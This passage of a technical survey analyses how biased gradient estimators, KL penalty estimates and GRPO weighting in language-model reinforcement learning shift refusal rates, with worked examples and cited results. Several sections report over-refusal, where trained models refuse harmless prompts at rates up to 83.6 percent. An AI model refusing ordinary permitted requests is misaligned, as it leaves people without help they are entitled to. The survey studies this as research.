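The researchers also checked whether updates raised the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowered it for tokens with negative advantage. In the first ten steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with vLLM, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction. With VeXact, none did, which is surprising. Tokens share parameters, so an update that moves one token's probability in the right direction can move another's in the wrong direction even when the gradient is exact.

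### Small disagreements and rare tokens

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the disagreement in log-odds, the logarithm of a token's probability divided by the probability of everything else. They found that its typical size hardly depends on how likely the token is. But its effect on the ratio does. If the training program gives a token probability p, and its log-odds are higher than the generating program's by ε, the ratio between the two probabilities is

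k = p + (1 − p)e^ε.

For ε = 1, the ratio is 2.70 for a token with a 1 percent probability and 1.02 for one with a 99 percent probability. A fixed cap on the ratio, such as 2, therefore mostly affects rare tokens, as PPO's clipping does. The ratio for a refusal that has become rare would reach the cap after a disagreement that barely changes the ratio for a common reply.

Using the exact ratio would remove this bias, but the ratio is too noisy. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, e^ε averaged about 7, while its square averaged about 9 million, because the two programs' outputs occasionally differed enormously. Yu and colleagues instead cap e^ε at the same value for every token, which gives rare tokens a looser cap on the ratio than common ones. Of the corrections they compared on three mixture-of-experts models, this one had the highest average score across five math benchmarks.

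### Correcting the mismatch or removing it

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that reweighting can't fully solve the problem. Even an unbiased correction optimizes the policy as the training program computes it, while users get the policy that the generating program computes. They instead switch from BF16 to FP16, which also uses 16 bits but has numbers eight times closer together near 1. The switch greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms and models. FP16 covers a narrower range of sizes, so the training program has to scale up small gradients to keep them from rounding to zero.

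Other engineers make the two programs do the same arithmetic. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents routines that give identical probabilities in vLLM and FSDP, and reports faster learning and higher rewards on grade-school math. For mixture-of-experts models, *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a method that records which experts the generating program used and reuses them in training.

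When exact agreement isn't practical, the best correction depends on the source of the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown puzzles for 40 steps. The generating program used 8-bit numbers in one set of runs and kept the original parameters throughout in another, so that its samples in the second set became increasingly outdated.

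| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit generation | Accuracy with outdated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance weighting, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Weighting and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The untrained model scored 8.2 percent, and training without either mismatch brought it to 46.5 percent.

Score centering takes the gradient of the current policy's log-probability, averages it over the policy that generated the samples, and subtracts that average from each sample's gradient. In the example where the refusal rate rose from 20 to 30 percent, the average is −0.10. Subtracting it removes the pull toward the old policy, so the estimate is zero when both choices have a reward of 1. But when only refusing has a reward of 1, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This is the exact gradient for the old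 policy, whereas the exact gradient for the current policy is 0.21. The error is small when the two policies are close but can become large as they drift apart.

Li and colleagues found that the gap between the two policies due to rounding stayed about constant during training. But with outdated parameters, the bias in one update widens the gap, which increases the bias in the next. PPO clipping did poorly partly because their setup measured ratios relative to the policy just before each batch, not the outdated policy that generated the text. In another group's earlier experiments, PPO still worked with outdated samples.

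### Three estimates of the KL penalty

The KL penalty is usually

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π_ref is the reference policy, often the model before reinforcement learning. This is an average over the current policy's own responses, so it mainly penalizes the policy for writing things that the reference would not. The opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's responses and mainly penalizes the policy for no longer writing things that the reference would.

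Trainers can't add up every response, so they estimate the penalty from samples. Let w be the reference's probability for a sampled choice divided by the current policy's. Three estimates are common:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½ (log w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of k1 over fresh samples is exactly the KL divergence. The same is true of k3, because w averages to 1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it usually has less variance. The average of k2 differs slightly from the KL divergence.

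An unbiased estimate of the penalty need not have an unbiased gradient. The true gradient includes the effect of the parameters on which samples the policy draws, and a program that simply differentiates the estimate misses this effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what each estimate does when a program uses it as a loss. The derivative of w is −w∇log π, and the derivative of −log w is ∇log π, so

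∇k3 = (1 − w)∇log π.

To average this over fresh samples, multiply by π and sum. The first part is Σ π∇log π, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. In the second part, πw equals π_ref, which leaves

−Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π).

GRPO normally uses k3 as a loss, which on average gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Used the same way, k1 has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. The k2 estimate is biased, but it is the only one of the three whose gradient is correct on average.

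### A lost refusal

The difference is greatest when training has almost eliminated something the reference often did. Suppose the reference refuses a request 90 percent of the time and the current policy refuses 0.1 percent of the time. Write p for the current probability and q for the reference's. The derivative of the true penalty with respect to the refusal logit θ is

p(1 − p)[log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))] = 0.000999 × (−9.10) = −0.009.

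The average derivative of k3 is p − q = −0.899. Training lowers the penalty, so a negative derivative raises the refusal rate. On average, k3 pushes the model back toward refusing about 99 times as hard as the true penalty would.

Almost all of that push comes from one sample in a thousand:

| Sampled reply | How often | k2 gradient | k3 gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1% | −6.80 | −898 |
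| Compliance | 99.9% | −0.0023 | −0.0009 |
| Average | | −0.009 | −0.899 |

A batch of 64 replies has a 94 percent chance of containing no refusal. In that case, the k3 gradient is −0.0009, a tenth of the true value and less than half the k2 gradient. If the batch contains one refusal, the k3 gradient jumps to about −14, roughly 1,500 times the true value. The trainer multiplies the penalty by a small coefficient, and many training programs also cap the size of each update, both of which may greatly reduce the jump's effect. If only one reply in a million were a refusal, the average k3 gradient would still be about −0.9, but a training run might never sample one.

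In the reverse case, where the reference refuses 0.1 percent of the time and the policy 90 percent, the two gradients are close, at 0.82 and 0.90. They are also close when the policies are similar, at −0.046 and −0.050 for p = 0.2 and q = 0.25.

Using k3 can also change where training ends, as in this example, where its biased gradient preserves more of the reference policy's behavior. Suppose the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, the reference refuses 90 percent of the time, and the penalty's coefficient is 0.1. By Tang and Munos's formulas for the best policy under each direction of the KL divergence, refusals fall to 0.04 percent under the true penalty but only to 8.9 percent under k3. Refusals are still common enough to sample at 8.9 percent, so a policy that starts at the reference could settle at that rate.

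### Experiments with KL penalties

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems, where the policy stayed close to the reference. The correct gradient and the k3 gradient gave about the same reward for a given KL divergence. Using k1 as a loss was the least efficient, as expected from a penalty that averages to zero. They also trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by reducing the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3 made little progress. Rare samples with huge gradients may be part of the reason, since the two models start far apart.

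A trainer can also subtract the estimate from the reward instead of differentiating it. The score-function method then accounts for the effect of the parameters on sampling. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared both uses of k1 and k3 by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, with a leave-one-out baseline and fresh samples:

| Estimate | Use | Average gradient | Training |
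|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Subtracted from the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 | Subtracted from the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

The lost refusal suggests why k3 is so harmful in the reward. In that case, a sampled refusal has a k3 value of about 892 because the reference was much more likely to refuse. Subtracting this value from the reward severely penalizes the model for refusing, as the reference would have done. The average derivative of the penalty is +0.89, which makes refusals even less likely.

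Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6 percent higher in relative terms on math and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama scored 16 percent higher on math and 4 percent higher on the science subjects. Shah and colleagues credit the unbiased gradient. But the same coefficient does not make the two penalties equally strong, and both gave better results when weaker, so a difference in strength may explain some of the gap. When they trained on outdated samples, where none of the four versions is unbiased, the same two were stable, more so than training without a penalty.

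The versions also differ in whether a token's update includes the divergence of later tokens. Subtracting k1 from the reward includes it, while a loss on each token counts only that token's own divergence. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the gradient should include the later divergence. They warn that subtracting it from the reward before GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards would change the objective, so they include it in the advantage after that division. On math problems, their method increased the share that their larger model solved within 16 attempts.

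Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, disagree about including the later tokens. They found that it doesn't help with long reasoning, and they recommend penalizing each token separately. They correct k3 by multiplying it by the token's current probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient restores the missing effect of the parameters on sampling, so each token's penalty and the gradient of that penalty are both correct on average. The disagreement is about which penalty to use, since both have unbiased estimators.

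## When a biased gradient changes the learned decision

A biased gradient doesn't necessarily produce a different model. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* reports recovering the parameters of a simulated chemical reaction with an error of 0.09 percent, using straight-through gradients. To get from "this estimator is biased" to "this model refuses more often because of it", several other things have to be true:

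1. The bias changes the gradient's direction, not only its length.
2. The change in direction affects the decision. It has to alter the odds of refusing, not just the wording of the reply.
3. The errors add up. A push toward refusing early in training may cancel against a later push the other way, or later gradients may correct it.
4. The total shift matters for how people use the model. If the software always picks the most likely option, a rise in the refusal probability from 20 to 30 percent changes nothing. If it samples, one more reply in ten is a refusal.

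### Rescaled gradients, other objectives and no objective

The mildest bias only rescales the gradient, as GRPO's group mean does when all groups are the same size. With small steps, training follows the same path at a different speed.

An update can also be the exact gradient of a different objective, in which case more training brings the model closer to the wrong target. This happens with GRPO's division by the reward spread and with the straight-through rule on the bowl-shaped reward. In the straight-through case, the average update is the gradient of p² − 0.9p, which is lowest at p = 0.45 and rises toward both ends, so training could go the wrong way.

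In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) found that a common reinforcement-learning update is not the gradient of any objective. Many reinforcement-learning programs multiply a reward that arrives k steps after an action by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The exact gradient of this discounted total also multiplies the update for the action at step t by γ^t. All eight popular algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed, including PPO, leave out γ^t, and only one of the eight papers mentioned it.

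Suppose a program makes two choices in a row and earns 1 only if it gets both right, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Each probability has its own parameter. Without the outer factor, the average updates to the two parameters are

γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂ and p₁ p₂(1 − p₂).

If these updates were the gradient of some objective, that objective would rise by the same total on any route between two policies. Starting with both probabilities near 0, raising p₁ to nearly 1 adds almost nothing, and then raising p₂ to nearly 1 adds 1. In the opposite order, the total is γ. When γ ≠ 1, the totals differ, so no such objective exists.

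Training still reaches the best policy here for any γ above 0, because both updates are always positive. Nota and Thomas's other example turns out much worse. A single parameter sets the probability p of picking option A at each of two consecutive choices. At the first choice, A earns 1 and B earns −1. At the second, A earns −2 and later 100, while B earns 2 and later −100. Always picking A is best whether one counts only the first reward or all of them. With γ = 0, however, the update counts the immediate reward at both choices, which gives

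2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p).

The update has the wrong sign, so training moves the policy toward always picking B, the worst possible result. The update still has an objective, −2p, because any continuous update to a single parameter is the gradient of its own integral.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the same kind of update as a biased approximation for the undiscounted reward. The update is exact when γ = 1, so GRPO, which has no discount factor, avoids this bias. Nota and Thomas caution that their proof doesn't cover the objective that PPO maximizes on a fixed batch.

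### What theory guarantees

Write the average update as ∇J + b, where b is the bias. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, assume that

‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇J‖² + ζ².

The m term shrinks with the true gradient, while ζ² stays constant. If ζ = 0 and m is below 1, the error is always shorter than the gradient, so the average update points less than 90 degrees from it. With suitable step sizes, training then brings the true gradient as close to zero as an unbiased method would. It may take 1/(1 − m) times as many steps, or 1/(1 − m)² times as many if noise is the main obstacle. If ζ is above 0, the squared length of the true gradient can stop falling at ζ²/(1 − m), and neither more steps nor larger batches will lower it.

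Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, prove that a broad class of methods can't improve on these rates in the worst case, apart from constant factors. But the condition on the bias is stricter than it needs to be. It excludes an update that triples every gradient, because the error is twice as long as the gradient, even though the direction is exactly right. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, instead require that the average update have a large enough component along the true gradient and that its overall size be limited, and the tripled gradient meets both conditions.

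However, a model can have a small gradient and still make the wrong decision. In the refusal example, the gradient p(1 − p) is close to zero both when the model almost always refuses and when it almost never does. If the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, and the estimator has a constant bias of −0.01, the average update is p(1 − p) − 0.01, which is positive only when p is between about 1 and 99 percent. With the same estimator and reward, a model that starts out refusing 2 percent of the time will end up refusing 99 percent of the time, while one that starts at 0.5 percent will learn never to refuse.

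Ajalloeian and Stich give a similar example, in which a constant bias keeps moving the parameter away from its best value. Their guarantee for the objective itself requires the gradient to be large whenever the objective is far from its best value, which isn't true of a model that is confidently wrong.

### One prompt or many

With right-or-wrong rewards, many training methods differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the average update for a prompt with success rate p is h′(p)∇p, where h depends on the method. Plain REINFORCE has h(p) = p. Training only on sampled correct answers gives approximately log p, and GRPO gives approximately 2 arcsin √p. If GRPO divided by the variance of the rewards instead of their standard deviation, h would be approximately the log-odds, log(p/(1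 − p)).

All these functions increase with p, so h′(p) is positive. If there is only one prompt, h′(p) can't change the gradient's direction, and every method reaches the same result with unlimited training. Davis and Recht add that with many prompts, the methods still share the same best policy if the model is flexible enough to solve every prompt. They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate.

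The weights matter if training stops early, even when each prompt has its own parameter. With large groups and small steps, plain REINFORCE takes 9.1 times as long to raise a success rate from 1 to 90 percent as from 50 to 90 percent, while GRPO takes 4.7 times as long. Stopping early will therefore leave a different mix of solved problems under each method.

Research on image classifiers found a similar pattern. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) gave some classes more weight than others and found little effect once a network could separate the training data, even with 5 percent of the labels flipped. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account of why the effect fades as training continues. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025),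 the weights moved the decision boundary early in training, and on data that no straight line could separate, the final effect depended on the model. Those classifiers learned from fixed data, whereas a reinforcement learning policy generates its own samples, so an early difference in weights can make an option too rare to sample later.

### A shared tendency to refuse

When prompts share parameters, weighting the prompts differently can reverse the direction of training. The following example uses invented numbers.

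Suppose 20 percent of the training prompts are harmful, and the model refuses half of them. The other 80 percent are benign, and the model refuses 5 percent of those. The reward is 1 for refusing a harmful prompt or complying with a benign one, and 0 otherwise. Training can adjust only a shared offset, which is added to the refusal logit of every prompt. Raising it makes the model refuse more of both the harmful and the benign prompts.

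The true gradient for the offset is

0.2 × 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.0475 = +0.012,

so training on the stated reward should make the model refuse slightly more. With GRPO's spread division and large groups, the average update is

0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.218 = −0.074,

so the model learns to refuse less. The division doubles the weight of the harmful prompts but multiplies that of the benign ones by 4.6, because the model already handles nearly all of them correctly.

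If training continues until the offset stops changing, the objectives lead to very different models:

| Objective for each prompt | Initial gradient | Final refusals, harmful | Final refusals, benign | Final expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | +0.012 | 57% | 6.6% | 0.862 |
| Log of success rate | +0.060 | 65% | 8.8% | 0.859 |
| Arcsine (GRPO, large groups) | −0.074 | 8.7% | 0.5% | 0.813 |
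| Log-odds | −0.600 | 0% | 0% | 0.800 |

The expected reward was 0.860 at the start, so GRPO makes this model worse by the trainer's own measure.

This result depends on the assumptions. With large groups, the true gradient and GRPO's update have opposite signs only if between 16 and 30 percent of the prompts are harmful. If the share stays at 20 percent, the signs differ only if the model refuses between 1.6 and 6.7 percent of benign prompts. The division can also increase refusals. If 80 percent of the prompts were harmful and the model refused 95 percent of them and half of the benign ones, the true gradient would reduce refusals and GRPO would increase them.

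Group size matters too. These figures come from Bay and Yearick's formula for finite groups:

| Responses per prompt | Average update without division | Average update with division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.009 | +0.016 |
| 8 | +0.011 | −0.001 |
| 16 | +0.011 | −0.027 |
| Very many | +0.012 | −0.074 |

In small groups, the replies to a benign prompt are usually all compliant, so the group contributes nothing to the gradient. At the common group size of eight, the contributions from the two kinds of prompt almost cancel.

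The most important assumption is that training can change only the shared offset. If each kind of prompt also has its own offset, with the same learning rate, the true gradient raises the refusal logit for harmful prompts by 0.062 per unit of learning rate and lowers it for benign prompts by 0.026. GRPO with large groups raises it for harmful prompts by 0.026 and lowers it for benign prompts by 0.249. Both methods then move both decisions in the right direction and reach perfect accuracy with unlimited training, but GRPO improves the benign prompts much faster than the harmful ones. A real model can usually distinguish many harmful requests from benign ones, so the full reversal is most plausible for borderline requests that it represents in similar ways.

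### Do prompts affect each other in practice?

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for how training on one response affects another. For a small learning rate η, one update on response y to prompt x changes the log-probability of response y′ to prompt x′ by about

η × A × ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′),

where A is the advantage of y. If the dot product is positive, rewarding one response makes the other more likely as well. If it is zero, the two don't affect each other.

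Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 math problems and found that correct solutions written by the original models became less likely as training went on. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose, but after about 300 steps the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the original model's. They attribute these declines to interference between problems. However, because the original models wrote the tracked solutions, a change in how the trained model writes could make them less likely even if it had found other correct solutions. The fall in problems solved is better evidence that the model lost some ability, but it doesn't show that interference was the cause.

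Other studies found less conflict. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found little interference between the gradients of correct and incorrect responses, either within a prompt or across a batch. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the gradients for math and for question answering stayed nearly perpendicular throughout training, although math performance later dropped. The paper cautions that this doesn't rule out interference in parts of the network. An average near zero could also result from pairs of prompts that help each other canceling out pairs that harm each other. None of these studies measured whether harmful and benign requests share a tendency to refuse, as the offset example requires.

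### Attributing a change to the estimator

Suppose a lab switches to a new estimator and its model starts refusing more. To test whether the estimator is responsible, the lab should train both versions from the same starting model, with the same prompts, reward and amount of computation, and change only one term. Replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO changes two terms, so that comparison can't separate their effects. Even removing only the division by the spread of rewards at least halves every nonzero update, so the lab should also try several learning rates for each version. If the two versions behave alike at suitable learning rates, the bias probably only rescaled the updates. In the offset example with large groups, no learning rate could make the two versions agree, because their updates have opposite signs.

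Each version also needs several random seeds. If the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 2.4 points. With ten runs each, it is 1.3 points. Testing each model on more prompts doesn't reduce this variation, because it comes from training.

The lab should compare the versions at equal reward as well as at equal computation. Refusal rates change during training, so a version that learns faster may look different only because it is further along. At equal reward, the lab should count refusals of harmful and benign prompts separately. With the proportions in the offset example, a model that refuses half of the harmful prompts and no benign ones has an expected reward of 0.9, and so does one that refuses 90 percent of the harmful prompts and 10 percent of the benign ones. If one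 version never reaches the other's reward, the lab can compare them only at equal computation.

These controls can show that the estimator caused the change, but not that its bias did, because changing the estimator usually changes the noise too. Matching the variance isn't enough to isolate the bias either, as the baseline tests by Chung and colleagues showed. On a problem small enough to list every response, the lab can remove the noise by training once on the estimator's exact average and once on the true gradient. If both runs use the same starting point and step sizes, any difference between them comes from the bias.

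A full-sized language model has too many possible responses for this, but the lab can freeze the model partway through training and draw a very large sample of responses. It can compute both estimators from that sample and check whether they would move the refusal rate in different directions. The comparison covers only one moment in training, so the lab would have to repeat it at several checkpoints.

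A specific bias may also produce a pattern that other causes would not. In the offset example, increasing the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 16 changes GRPO's average update from +0.016 to −0.027, while the update without division by the spread stays positive. If a real model's refusals followed the same pattern with the total number of responses per update held constant, that would be good evidence that the division was responsible.

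## Refusing, abstaining and stating confidence

Refusals seem unusually vulnerable to estimator bias because they are much shorter than most answers, and their first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses. On some harmful prompts, a model almost never samples a refusal. But refusal rates also change for reasons unrelated to the estimator, and the clearest evidence that an estimator changed a learned decision comes from models' stated probabilities.

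### A short refusal and a long answer

Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and an answer has 400. GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so with an advantage of +1, each token of the refusal gets a weight of 0.05 and each token of the answer gets 0.0025. With an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.05 and −0.0025. The refusal's per-token weight is 20 times as large in both cases, so the division doesn't favor refusing or complying by itself, and the reward determines whether the update makes a response more or less likely.

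We can work out the average update for the opening token, which makes the choice. If the model refuses with probability p, all refusals earn f(1), all answers earn f(0), and the baseline is the expected reward, the average is

p(1 − p)(f(1) − f(0)) × [(1 − p)/20 + p/400].

The bracket is always positive, so the update from a single prompt has the right sign. But prompts where refusals are rare get more weight, because the bracket is about 0.05 when the model refuses 1 percent of the time and 0.003 when it refuses 99 percent of the time. In the earlier example of a shared tendency to refuse, the model refused half of the harmful prompts and 5 percent of the benign ones. Length division would give the benign prompts about 1.8 times as much weight as the harmful ones. If the harmful prompts keep their original weight, the update to the shared offset changes from +0.012 to −0.019, so the model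 learns to refuse less.

The average update can have the wrong sign even on a single prompt if some refusals are longer and better than others. Suppose a grader gives 0.55 to a curt refusal of 20 tokens, 1 to an 80-token refusal that explains itself, and 0 to a harmful answer of 400 tokens. Half of the refusals are curt, and both kinds open with the same words. Both kinds score higher than the harmful answer, so the exact gradient always favors refusing. With length division, the average update favors refusing only while the model refuses less than about 90 percent of the time. Above that rate, curt refusals score below the average reward, and their large per-token penalties also apply to the opening words they share with the better refusals. The effect should fade as training replaces the curt refusals with longer ones.

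Length division also lets errors in the baseline bias the gradient. Ordinarily, a baseline adds no bias because its effects on the different responses cancel. Suppose refusing and answering earn the same reward, but PPO's critic predicts a reward that is 0.1 too high. Every advantage is then −0.1, and the short refusals get 20 times the penalty per token, so the model learns to refuse less. If the critic's prediction were too low, the model would learn to refuse more.

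### When every sampled reply is harmful

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, study what happens when a model rarely gives a safe reply. With a reward of 1 for safe replies and 0 for harmful ones, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both. If each reply is safe with probability p, the chance that a group of G replies is mixed in this way is

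1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance that a reply is safe | Mixed groups, 8 replies | Mixed groups, 64 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |

In a preliminary experiment with this reward, half of the groups of eight contained only harmful replies, so the reward gave no signal there.

When a model rarely refuses, a sample of its replies may contain no refusals to learn from. This is a limit of sampling and not in itself a bias. Suppose a model refuses 1 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The exact gradient is 0.0099. With groups of eight and a leave-one-out baseline, about 92 percent of groups contain no refusal and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others contain a single refusal and give 0.125. The average over all groups is 0.0099, so sampling more groups brings the estimate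 closer to the exact gradient. In a short run, however, the result can look the same as a bias against refusing. If a model refuses once in 100,000 replies, there is a 45 percent chance that 80,000 replies will contain no refusal.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also observed that harmful replies to difficult prompts became more varied during training. They blame the entropy bonus, which rewards variety whether the replies are safe or not. When the advantages are all zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty still affect the policy. Among a set of harmful replies, the best policy is then proportional to

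π_ref^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H),

and the two λ's are the coefficients of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Both were 1 in these experiments, so α is one half. Two harmful replies with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent would move to 75 and 25 percent.

The formula covers only harmful replies, but applying it to refusals too suggests another risk. Suppose the reference policy gives one refusal a probability of 50 percent and spreads the rest evenly over 100 harmful answers. If all 101 replies earned the same reward, the refusal's probability would fall to 9 percent, because there are far more ways to comply than to refuse. An exact gradient would have the same effect, since the entropy bonus is part of the objective.

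The results of GRPO training differed greatly between models. The table gives percentages before and after training. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests, while the XSTest figures are for harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 → 32.6 | 8.3 → 32.0 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
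| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 → 27.7 | 4.5 → 2.2 | 0.4 → 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0 → 31.9 | 63.6 → 24.0 | 1.2 → 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3 → 18.8 | 54.0 → 7.7 | 0.4 → 25.6 |

The same method left over-refusal (the refusal of harmless prompts) unchanged in one model and raised it to a quarter of all replies in another. The estimator alone can't explain that difference. Over-refusal rose most in the model whose harmful replies fell most, as one would expect if the same tendency to refuse affects replies to both harmful and harmless prompts. The rise in Qwen3-4B's harmful replies on StrongREJECT is harder to explain, since the same model improved on HarmBench.

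Training can also succeed when most groups seem to carry no information. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 800 harmful requests that it already refused and 800 rewritten ones that it answered. Complying earned a reward of 0, and refusing earned between 0.55 and 1, depending on the quality of the refusal. Refusals of the rewritten requests rose from 0 to 48 percent. The researchers then collected the model's best refusals, added synthetic ones where it had produced none, and used supervised training to make the behavior more consistent.

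The starting figure of 0 percent may be slightly too low, because the researchers picked the rewritten requests that the model complied with, and it might have refused some on a second try. The requests that the model already refused may also have contributed more to training than the researchers assumed. They argue that both sets of prompts gave almost no gradient, which is correct when all the replies comply, because every reward is then exactly 0. But when all the replies refuse, GRPO divides small differences in quality by an equally small spread, which gives advantages of normal size.

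Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, avoid the sampling problem by telling the model in the prompt that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. They then remove this instruction from the prompts and train on the replies that a safety filter accepts.

### Over-refusal without a sampled gradient

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of responses that the trainer supplies. It doesn't sample a choice, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient for each batch. If supervised fine-tuning also causes over-refusal, over-refusal after reinforcement learning is weak evidence of a biased gradient estimator.

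DirectRefusal, an earlier method that trains reasoning models to refuse without reasoning first, causes over-refusal, sometimes far more than GRPO does. When Lee and colleagues tested it on the harmless XSTest prompts, the refusal rate rose from 5.2 to 83.6 percent in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, from 1.2 to 61.6 percent in one with 1.7 billion, and from 0.8 to 32 percent in one with 4 billion.

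In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models then refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as how to "kill a python process". In one model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes also rose to about 10 percent before falling.

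They also estimated how strongly training on one prompt affects the response to another, using 25 prompts of each kind. Harmful prompts and harmless ones that resembled them strongly influenced each other throughout training. This supports the assumption behind the shared-offset example, at least for borderline requests. When Lu and colleagues first trained the models' internal representations to separate the two kinds of prompt, later safety training caused less over-refusal.

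Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why models refuse harmless requests even when the training data include correct, helpful answers to such requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts were similar to one another, so they added up in a few directions. They were also closer to the gradient for refusing a harmless request than to the gradient for answering it. Training on harmful prompts can therefore outweigh the correct examples even when there is no error in the gradient.

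### Likelihood displacement

An exact gradient can also make a model refuse less when the training data prefer refusals. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses without sampling new ones. DPO raises the difference

log π(preferred) − log π(rejected).

The difference between the preferred and rejected responses can grow while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls more. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be harmless variants of the preferred one or may mean the opposite.

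Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make the opposite answer, "Yes", more likely. A language model computes each token's score from a list of numbers for the token and a list that represents the text so far. Suppose each list has only one number, so the score is the product of the two, and the tokens' numbers are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation of the text in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. A step of size 1 then changes the three scores by +1, −1 and −2. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows, as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both. If the probabilities start at 5 percent for "Yes", 85 for "No" and 10 for "Never", they end at about 29, 68 and 3 percent.

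Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models trained on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 85 percent to as little as 1 percent, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

They then tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more often. For each unsafe request in SORRY-Bench, a model wrote two responses, and a judge preferred refusals to other responses. When both responses were the same type, a reward model chose between them. In more than 70 percent of cases, both were refusals. After DPO training, the share of training prompts that the models refused fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals of test prompts fell by similar amounts.

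For longer responses, the theory suggests that displacement is worst when the model represents the two responses in similar ways. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the model's internal representations over the positions of the preferred and the rejected response. Razin and colleagues score each pair by

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where a higher score means more displacement. In the refusal experiment, they adjusted the score for length and trained only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusals then increased instead of falling. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less.

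The estimator can't be the cause here. DPO's loss is a smooth function of the two log-probabilities, so there is no discrete choice to differentiate through, and the theory assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Training widened the gap between two refusals, as the objective rewards, but the objective doesn't reward refusing more often.

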